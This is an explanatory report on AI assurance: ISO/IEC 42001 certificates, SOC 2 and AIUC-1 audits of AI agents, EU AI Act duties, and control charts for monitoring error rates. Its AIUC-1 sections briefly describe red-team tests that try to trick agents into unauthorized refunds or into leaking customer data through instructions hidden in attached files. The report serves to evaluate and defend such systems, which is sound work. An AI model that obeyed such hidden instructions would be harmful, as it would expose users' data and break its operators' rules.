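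Large organisations can have their services or offices certified separately. Amazon Web Services' first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four named services, including the one through which customers rent AI models. KPMG (2025) announced a certificate for KPMG International, the London-based entity at the centre of the accounting network, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had earned their own. A KPMG client in another country can't tell from the brand name whether a certificate covers the office it deals with. Certificate holders also differ widely in what they do. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) reports that the lower house of Bahrain's parliament now has a certificate.

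"Certified" therefore doesn't mean the same thing for each of these organisations, and the scope statement explains only part of the difference. The rest is in the statement of applicability, which lists any of the 38 controls the organisation left out. The certificate must give the version of that statement (Auditdata's is version 2, from March 2026), but neither the certifier nor the holder has to publish it, and the audit report is confidential. People affected by a certified company's AI can read only a sentence or two about scope. Job applicants in New York get more, since they can read an employer's impact ratios, although those are flawed.

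Outsiders can check that a certificate is genuine. A certifier must confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, except in rare cases such as a security risk. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) describes a public database in which buyers can look up accredited certificates of all kinds and receive an alert if one lapses. Such a database would have solved one problem in New York, where nobody could produce a list of employers with current audits.

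### How many organisations have one

Most estimates of the number of certified organisations come from companies that benefit commercially if certificates seem rare and desirable. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026. NovelVista, a training company, cited industry estimates of about 350 by mid-year, and Aventra claimed in October to be one of fewer than 400. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the number should be growing.

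The ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates from accredited certifiers, is a more reliable source. Its 2025 edition was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001 and 739,390 for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were valid at the end of 2025. If the vendors' figures are roughly right, there are more than 3,000 ISO 9001 certificates for every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

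### What the older certificates achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that hardly any organisation has completed a three-year certification cycle. Researchers have studied older management system standards for decades, and their main difficulty has been separating the effects of certification from the fact that well-run firms are more likely to seek it.

In *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability* (2002), Iñaki Heras, Gavin Dick and Martí Casadesús compared 400 certified Spanish companies with 400 uncertified ones over several years. The certified companies performed better, but they had already done so before they were certified, and the researchers found no evidence that certification improved their results. Comparing the two groups only after certification would have made the certificate look like the cause of the difference.

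Later work was more favourable. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and wages. Injury rates at the adopters fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

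Faster growth after certification doesn't prove that the products got better. *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), by Ann Terlaak and Andrew King, followed American manufacturing plants over eleven years. It also found that plants grew faster after certification, especially in industries where buyers have trouble judging suppliers, but operational improvements didn't seem to explain the growth. The certificate apparently worked as a signal that won customers. Makers of AI products can expect the same commercial benefit, whether or not their systems improve.

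ISO 14001 is a closer parallel to AI ethics, because pollution, like an unfair refusal, mostly hurts people who aren't the company's customers. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution. They estimated that certification reduced the time plants spent in breach of clean air rules by about 25 days a year. This modest benefit is the best evidence that a management-system certificate can reduce harm to outsiders. But these plants also faced government inspectors and legal pollution limits, which gave them a reason to use their management systems well and gave the researchers something to measure. Few AI systems are subject to such limits.

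Other researchers studied how certified organisations apply the standards. Olivier Boiral interviewed staff at nine Canadian organisations with ISO 14001 certificates for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that much of the system was ceremonial. People prepared documents for the auditors and otherwise worked much as before. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed 172 Chinese firms with ISO 9000 certificates for *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006) to learn why some followed the standard in daily work while others only appeared to follow it for the audit. Firms followed the standard more closely when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses.

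The Chinese findings are evidence against the idea that a certificate lets customers skip their own checks. If certified firms follow their procedures partly because customers are watching, a certificate becomes less reliable as more customers rely on it alone.

### Certified companies that did serious harm

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for that use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under European law. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the implants or the company's business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came.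 French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law now requires unannounced visits to such manufacturers, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to agree audit dates with the client in advance. An AI company can prepare for a visit even more easily than PIP could, because it can change a model's settings in minutes.

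Social certification has failed too. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court eventually convicted two men of arson, but locked exits and barred windows had trapped many of the workers. Noticing a locked fire exit takes no technical training, so it is hard to be confident that auditors will notice flaws in an AI system that aren't visible on a site visit.

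These are notorious cases from an industry with millions of certificates, so we can't use them to estimate how often certified companies do serious harm. But they expose a weakness that a dishonest company can exploit. Management-system auditors work mostly from what the company shows them and assume that it wants to find its own mistakes. That assumption is fair for an honest but disorganised company, which can benefit a lot from an audit.

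### The case for the standard

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't certify products, but its supporters can still consider it worthwhile because the ISO standards provide shared definitions of AI systems, life-cycle stages, and roles such as producer, provider and customer. AstraZeneca's staff needed many meetings to agree on what counted as AI. Shared definitions also let a bank in Canada and a software firm in India use the same terms in a contract. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, Davies presents the standard to privacy professionals as a template they can adopt. Many smaller organisations will probably use it this way, whether or not they ever pay for a certificate.

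Supporters also value the certifier's regular visits. Most voluntary ethics audits happen once, and nobody returns to see whether the company acted on the findings. A certifier comes back every year, checks whether the company corrected the nonconformities found last time, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it didn't. That gives the company a reason to maintain its procedures after the initial enthusiasm fades. It also makes the company accountable to its certifier, and indirectly to customers who insist on a certificate. The people affected by its AI gain less, because they can complain to the certifier, but the certifier can't order the company to reconsider a loan decision, for example.

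Lawmakers can also build on the standard instead of writing their own rules for how a company should organise itself. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the frameworks for judging whether a company manages the risk of discrimination reasonably. In Europe, SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, has published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and DIN (2026), its German counterpart, has issued a draft European version of ISO/IEC 42006. Even with European adoption, a certified company may not comply with the EU's AI Act, which has its own quality management requirements. A standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the European Commission also cites it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

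The argument about law is stronger for the standard than for the certificate. A legislature can require impact assessments in the standard's terms and add what the standard leaves out, such as a maximum error rate or a duty to publish results. If the legislature accepts the certificate as proof of good conduct, it accepts objectives that each company set for itself. Private customers can also ask for more than the certificate, without waiting for legislation. A bank, for example, can require a software firm to provide its statement of applicability, objectives and latest audit report along with the certificate as a condition of purchase.

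## SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents

Companies that buy software, especially in the United States, often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the seller runs and protects its systems. A full report lists what the accountant tested and what went wrong, so it gives the buyer much more detail than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, announced that it would pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers or paying refunds. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance.

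### What a SOC 2 report contains

A firm that runs software for 500 banks can pay an independent accountant to examine its controls once, then give every bank the same System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. This spares the firm 500 separate inspections, and many of the banks couldn't afford to do their own. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents the reports as a way to assess the risks of outsourcing.

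The accountant works from the AICPA's trust services criteria, which set out what the firm's controls should achieve. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the firm decides whether to add the others. Fairness isn't a category. The closest is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time, and a lending model could do all of that while still refusing loans to far too many women.

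For a SOC 2 report, a firm's managers write a description of the system and its controls, and state that the description is accurate. An accountant then gives an opinion. In a type 1 report, the opinion covers the design of the controls on a single date, while in a type 2 report it also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

For example, the firm might promise to cut off departing employees' access within a day. For a type 1 report, the accountant would check that the procedure could achieve this. For a type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 people who left during the year and compare the date each one left with the date their access ended. If two of them kept their access for a week, the accountant lists an exception, and the managers can add an explanation. The accountant qualifies the opinion only if the failures are serious enough that the firm missed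 one of the criteria, so a report with a clean opinion can still contain a dozen exceptions. Buyers have to read the tables of tests at the back to find them.

Only customers and others who know enough to interpret a SOC 2 report may receive it, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. The people whose data the audited firm holds normally can't read it. The firm can also commission a public version, called SOC 3, but it leaves out the auditor's tests and their results.

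### How accountants came to AI agents

Accountants saw AI as a natural extension of this work. PwC launched an assurance service for AI systems in June 2025. In July, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that argued for the whole profession's role in AI assurance.

The AICPA is updating SOC 2. Umesh reports that the AICPA's draft of new criteria adds "points of focus" on subjects such as training data, model monitoring, automated decisions and attempts to manipulate an AI system through its prompts. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November the AICPA also proposed changes to the rules for the managers' description.

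Under the existing criteria, points of focus are guidance, so a firm can meet a criterion without addressing each one. Unless the AICPA changes that, a clean SOC 2 report won't prove that anyone examined the firm's AI. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Firms may adopt them early, but a twelve-month examination starting on 31 December 2027 would not produce a report until about the start of 2029.

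*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the AICPA's partnership with AIUC on 19 October. The partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) says it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1's technical tests, which testers repeat every quarter. AIUC had launched only in July 2025, with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025).

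### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the July 2026 edition of AIUC's standard. The standard has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A company must limit the data an agent can reach, keep one customer's data away from another, log what the agent does and tell users that they are dealing with AI. It must also name someone to approve each kind of important change.

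Six of the requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months. Testers try to trick the agent into breaking its rules. They also look for harmful answers (including biased and deceptive ones), answers outside its job, invented facts, misuse of its tools and any further risks the company has listed. In AIUC's worked example, the tester tries to get an agent to issue an unauthorized refund. The auditor separately checks the agent's permissions, its refund limit and records of its past actions.

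AIUC-1 is therefore much closer to an output audit than ISO/IEC 42001 is, and it could catch an agent that misbehaves even when the company's documentation is excellent. But the test requirements set no maximum failure rate, and they base the scope and methods of testing on the risks the company has identified.

Many of the controls are also optional. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing, counts 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. According to AIUC's filing, the optional controls include flagging high-risk answers for human review and letting users stop or redirect the agent. A company "may" also take measures to detect and reduce bias, although the outside tests must look for biased answers.

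These choices probably reflect who helped to write the standard. Schellman (2026), an accounting and certification firm, credits a consortium of more than 60 corporate security chiefs with helping to develop it. They buy AI agents and worry most about leaks and attacks. A shopper who is wrongly refused a refund by an agent would care more about reaching a human.

### Who tests, who audits and who signs

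*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against the standard. The client and the auditor's side first agree on which agents to assess. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards, help the client fill them, and test the agent. The audit comes last, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks in total.

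AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditor's work and issues the AIUC-1 certificate. The auditor doesn't have to run adversarial tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of policies, processes and operational controls, so a buyer who sees BSI's name shouldn't assume that BSI tested the product.

An accounting firm signs the SOC 2 opinion and is accountable for it under professional standards, and a state board can revoke the firm's licence. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. But ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can get accredited by a national body that doesn't own the standard.

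Because one company runs all the tests, AIUC could give similar agents the same attacks and score their answers the same way. Their results would then be far more comparable than two ISO certificates. Buyers would benefit only if AIUC published the failure rates, which its standard doesn't require.

### Three leaks in a thousand attempts

Suppose a vendor's agent answers questions from customers of online shops. Testers try 1,000 times to make it reveal one shopper's details to another and succeed three times.

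Three leaks in 1,000 attempts is a measured failure rate of 0.3%. Because of chance, the agent's true rate against such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The choice of attacks matters even more. If all three leaks came from just 20 attempts in which the testers hid instructions in an attached file, the agent failed 15% of the time against that trick. An attacker who discovered it would use it instead of the methods in the other 980 attempts. The testers also have to decide what counts as a leak. A home address clearly does, but they might disagree about a first name.

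The vendor repairs the agent, and the testers repeat the 1,000 attempts without a single leak. If the repair had achieved nothing, they would get a clean result only about 5% of the time:

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05.

So the repair probably helped, but if it had only reduced leaks to one in 1,000, the retest would still have come out clean about 37% of the time. The clean result is also less reassuring if the vendor's engineers tuned the agent to resist the attacks the testers used.

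AIUC-1 requires safeguards against leaks but does not state how many leaks are too many, so someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The acceptable number may well differ between an agent for a pizza chain and one for a psychiatric clinic. AIUC recommends that the report record the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. In its view, an institution that uses an agent must decide for itself whether that risk is acceptable, which is sensible provided that the institution gets the report.

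Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor, explains that companies deal with weaknesses found in testing before receiving the certificate. The vendor in the example would therefore hold the same certificate as a competitor whose agent never leaked anything.

The SOC 2 report might not mention the leaks. Suppose the vendor's control is to have the agent tested every quarter and to fix serious faults within 30 days. If its engineers fixed this fault in ten days, the control worked and the accountant has no exception to report. If they took 45 days, the accountant would report an exception for the missed deadline, not for the leaks. A buyer who wants to know how often the agent leaks also has to ask for the test results.

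Those results also go out of date, because quarterly tests miss two of every three monthly releases. The vendor must test important changes itself before release, but it also writes the policy defining which changes are important. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a new model, new tools or wider permissions should prompt a fresh assessment of whatever the change affects. That would be a better rule for AIUC-1's outside tests than a fixed three-month interval.

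### What the client leaves out

Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also chooses which product to submit and which of its tools and data are in scope. Sigman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but a company that mainly wants a badge for its website has an incentive to start with the safest.

Combining a SOC 2 report with an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't solve this problem. The report might cover the vendor's servers and the certificate its shopping agent, while the buyer wants the vendor's new billing agent, which neither covers. Desai warns that customers can mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. The Cloud Security Alliance added AIUC-1 to its public registry in June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). This should help buyers check that a certificate is genuine, but they still need to know exactly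 what it covers.

Even if the audit covered the right agent, the buyer's settings can change what it does. A shop that raises an agent's refund limit to $5,000 can't rely on tests done with a $50 limit. AIUC itself argues that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set up the system safely. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

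### Advice, tests and insurance from the same company

AIUC writes the standard, helps clients meet it, tests their agents, issues their certificates and offers them insurance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier couldn't also help its client meet the standard. Cabahu, which sells help with preparation, says AIUC-1's auditors may not provide such help. That rule is hard to reconcile with AIUC both helping clients and testing their agents. If AIUC's staff suggest a safeguard in week two and test it in week five, they have a reason to want it to pass.

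Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, a conflict that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that earns money from these audits, also thinks an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review, but calls the AICPA's partnership with AIUC promising.

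AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, is a good precedent. It inspected the boilers it insured because every explosion cost it money. The same incentive could work for AI agents. If AIUC earned $50,000 for certifying an agent and insured it for $1 million, overlooking a fault that added ten percentage points to the chance of a full claim would cost AIUC $100,000 on average.

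However, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. If a client doesn't buy it, AIUC risks only its reputation by being lenient. AIUC's incentive to be strict is also weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk. And an insurer has no financial interest in preventing harm that doesn't lead to claims, such as discrimination that customers never notice.

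Insurance gives vendors a reason to undergo an audit if the audit gets them cover or a lower premium. It can also give a business that suffers a loss some chance of compensation, which a certificate alone does not. Individual customers would benefit only if they could show that the agent had harmed them and that the policy covered the harm.

### Promises of fast and easy reports

Sellers often need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract, so they want one quickly. Some software companies meet this demand by collecting evidence automatically, drafting policies and introducing clients to auditors. Automatic collection can improve an audit, since software can check every employee's access, while an auditor might check 25. But an auditor who gets most of their clients through one software company has a strong reason to keep that company happy.

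Some accountants warn that high-volume SOC work, with its promises of "fast and easy" reports, may sacrifice quality and objectivity, the Journal of Accountancy reports. The AICPA clarified its independence rules for this kind of engagement, effective 15 June 2026. According to the journal, it has also told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, which risks to look for in SOC 2 engagements.

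The AICPA is also looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. Its notice doesn't name the vendor or say whether the allegations are true, so it isn't evidence that anyone issued a sham report. The AICPA promises to act against any members who broke professional standards, avoided peer review or worked without a licence, and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

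State boards publish accountants' licences, and the AICPA keeps a public file of peer review results, so buyers can look up the firm that signed a SOC 2 report in a few minutes. Neither source covers the technical tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate, because AIUC isn't an accounting firm.

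## Quality management and monitoring after sale under the EU AI Act

Vendors buy SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates because customers ask for them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require companies that sell "high-risk" AI in the EU to manage quality and monitor their products even if customers don't ask. It treats such AI much as older EU laws treat lifts and toys. The manufacturer makes sure the product meets legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it, monitors how it performs after sale and reports serious incidents. However, no outsider checks most high-risk AI before sale, and these duties will have no practical effect before December 2027.

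### What a provider must do

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. The Act also covers AI in products that need an outside safety check under older EU laws, such as many medical devices. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

*Article 17*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every provider of high-risk AI to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act lists thirteen things the system must cover, including testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and a statement of who is responsible for what. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market.

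Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose their own objectives, whereas a provider's quality management system must ensure compliance with the law. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the Act often leaves the details to the provider. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure.

Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step known as conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains who carries it out:

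- For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and no outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the EU's official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products.
- For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product. For many medical devices, this means a notified body.

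The Act calls the provider's own assessment "internal control", but accountants use that term differently, so "self-assessment" is clearer.

In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) interpreted the draft Act as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. They define auditing broadly, as any structured check against rules or norms. A notified body's work would also count as an audit in the accounting sense, because it is independent and returns periodically to check that the provider still follows its quality management system. Self-assessment would not, because the provider judges its own AI system.

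After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. Importers and distributors must check for the mark and the declaration, but they don't have to test the system. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who sees no number can assume that the provider assessed the system itself.

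### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took effect six days before that deadline. The main dates are now:

| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
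| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules on post-market monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73) cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the article that defines those systems. It didn't postpone the rules themselves, but the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides about the proposal, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so such duties have no practical effect before then. A company that sells hiring software in December 2026 therefore doesn't have to monitor it or report incidents under the Act.

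The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Both were real problems. For example, a company can't easily meet a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy if nobody has explained what that means. But providers can comply without standards, and the Commission was already preparing guidelines to fill the gap.

The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider has until August 2030 to comply. Such exemptions are normal in product law because they avoid scrapping existing products, such as lifts, whenever the rules change. For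 software, the exemption rewards companies for rushing to release a product just before the deadline and then not significantly improving it.

The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their organisations. Two makers of hiring tools may therefore measure errors differently, which would make it hard for an authority comparing their plans to tell which tool is worse.

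### The standard for quality management

A provider is presumed to comply with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that doubts the product must then prove that the product breaks the law.

The quality management standard, drafted as prEN 18286, is the first standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October. Providers can therefore already use an official text to prepare for Article 17.

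CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one of the first building blocks, with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, so its claim that the standard "changes everything" is too strong. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open for comment in May. A provider that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a proper system for testing its product, but it will need other standards, or its own arguments, to show that the results are good enough.

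These standards will determine much of what the Act means in practice, so it matters who writes them. Experts from industry, academia and society join the drafting committee through national standards bodies. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in this work. The request is reasonable, because the public can read every amendment to the Act but has far less chance of finding out why a committee chose one test for bias over another.

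### A CV-screening tool goes on sale

Suppose a firm in Lyon with 120 employees develops software that reads CVs and forwards or rejects each applicant. It plans to launch the tool in January 2028, after the new rules take effect.

Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the tool is probably high-risk. A provider can claim an exception by arguing that its tool performs only a minor task and poses no significant risk, but not if the tool profiles people, as a CV screener does. A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which New York's audit law doesn't impose.

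The Lyon firm sets up its quality management system. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies simplify some parts of such a system. Previously, only firms with fewer than ten employees could do this. The required level of protection is supposed to stay the same, though it isn't obvious how a simpler system will always achieve that.

The firm then carries out the self-assessment. The procedure, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, fits on a single page. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, then compares the tool's technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and finally checks that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. In the firm's tests, experienced recruiters disagreed with the tool on 4% of CVs. The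 firm decides that this is accurate enough, records the figure, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool.

### capAI's three documents

The official procedure gives a provider little idea of how to carry out these steps. Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues (2022) wrote *capAI* to fill this gap. The team, from Oxford and Bologna, based it on the draft Act, so a company using it today would have to update the legal references. It produces three documents:

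- The internal review protocol takes the company through the life of the system, from design and development to evaluation, operation and retirement. The company records what could go wrong at each stage, what it did about it and who is responsible. This document normally stays inside the company.
- The summary datasheet collects the information that the company must enter in the EU's public database.
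- The external scorecard is an optional summary for customers and other outsiders. It covers the system's purpose, its values, its data and how the company governs it.

For the Lyon firm, the protocol would probably be the most useful. Its questions cover operation and retirement as well as design, so someone would have to decide before the launch who reads complaints and when to switch the tool off. An outsider would see only the datasheet and perhaps the scorecard. The firm fills in all three documents itself, so a favourable scorecard is the firm's own claim rather than an audit result, though an auditor could check it.

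### From a fault to an incident report

Employers who buy the tool must also assign trained people to oversee it, follow the instructions, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance, from employers or other sources, for as long as it is in use.

In May 2028 the firm releases an update that changes how the tool reads employment dates, and it starts to treat parental leave as unemployment. An employer in Dublin notices that the tool is rejecting far more mothers than before. Discrimination against mothers very probably counts as a serious incident under the Act, because the definition includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition also covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and major disruption of critical infrastructure.

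The employer must stop using the tool and immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. The provider must report the incident to the Irish authority as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the problem, or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and it may not change the tool in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities.

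The provider must then repair, disable, withdraw or recall the tool and warn its other customers. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that a self-learning system makes after sale are exempt if the provider planned for them and documented them in the original assessment. An accidental change in how the tool treats parental leave wouldn't be exempt.

If the Lyon firm had also built the general-purpose model its tool runs on, it would report to the European Commission's AI Office instead. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most such systems and the power to inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and impose fines.

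All this makes the provider more accountable to the authorities than any certificate would, though it helps the rejected mothers less. The authority passes the report to the national equality body, but the Act doesn't require the provider or the employer to tell the applicants about the fault or to reconsider them. They would have to learn of it some other way and sue under discrimination law.

### Catching smaller faults with a control chart

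The employer in Dublin noticed the fault because it was large. A rise in errors from 4% to 5% would be much harder to notice. Factories have had methods for detecting such small changes since 1924, when Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone, drew the first control chart.

Suppose the Lyon firm pays recruiters to re-read a random sample of 400 CVs every week and count the tool's mistakes. At the normal rate of 4%, it expects 16 mistakes, but chance alone will produce 12 in one week and 21 in another. The standard upper control limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

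0.04 + 3√(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.069.

This is about 6.9%, or 27.8 mistakes, so 28 mistakes raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once every 300 weeks, or nearly six years.

If an update doubles the error rate to 8%, the chart has about a four in five chance of triggering an alarm in the first week. If the rate rises only to 5%, a week's sample has about a 5% chance of containing the 28 or more mistakes that trigger an alarm, so the firm would wait 21 weeks on average. In that time, a tool that reads 100,000 CVs a week would make about 21,000 extra mistakes.

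A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is faster because it includes results from earlier weeks. The firm sets a reference value of 18 mistakes a week, halfway between the normal 16 and the 20 it would expect at a 5% error rate. Each week it adds the number of mistakes above 18 to a running total, or subtracts the number below 18, but never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 17.

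Suppose the next seven weeks bring 21, 19, 22, 20, 18, 23 and 21 mistakes. None of these would raise an alarm on the first chart. The running total on the second chart goes 3, 4, 8, 10, 10, 15 and 18, which raises an alarm in the seventh week. If the true error rate is 5%, the second chart takes roughly nine weeks on average to raise an alarm, and its false alarms are about as rare as the first chart's.

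Neither chart is much use for spotting harm to a small group. Suppose a tenth of the applicants are over 55 and the tool's error rate for them doubles to 8%. The overall rate rises only to 4.4%, and the first chart raises an alarm in about 1% of weeks. A separate chart for the 40 older applicants in each sample would do better, but it would still miss the change in nine weeks out of ten, so the firm would have to sample more of the older applicants' CVs.

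The firm also needs permission to hold data on ethnicity and other sensitive characteristics. The Omnibus allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would work, and requires them to delete it afterwards. This could help fill gaps like those that weakened New York's audits, although applicants could still decline to answer.

Control charts also measure change only against the starting figure. If the tool was already wrong about 4% of applicants at launch, the chart shows no problem as long as the rate stays at 4%. The firm can use the chart to detect changes, but somebody still has to decide whether the starting rate was acceptable.

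### Control charts on medical AI

Researchers have tried these methods mostly on medical AI. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Ghada Zamzmi and colleagues (2024), largely from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used them to monitor the images going into a system rather than its diagnoses. Software measured how much each image differed from the type the system was built for, and a control chart tracked those measurements over time.

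The software recognised 98% of CT images taken at the wrong angle and 98% of images that weren't chest X-rays. It found 85% of children's chest X-rays among those of adults, a harder task. In a simulated hospital whose images changed at a known moment, the chart detected a switch from chest X-rays to other images at once, a switch from adults to children within a day, and a change of CT angle within a few days, with few false alarms.

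These are good results, but the changes were abrupt and fairly obvious, and the study doesn't show that an alarm means worse diagnoses. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) examined that link in *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data*, using chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their methods detected a change in the images when COVID-19 arrived, but the AI model's measured performance stayed about the same. A hospital that monitors only its inputs will therefore investigate some harmless changes, but it can miss a change in its patients if it monitors only performance.

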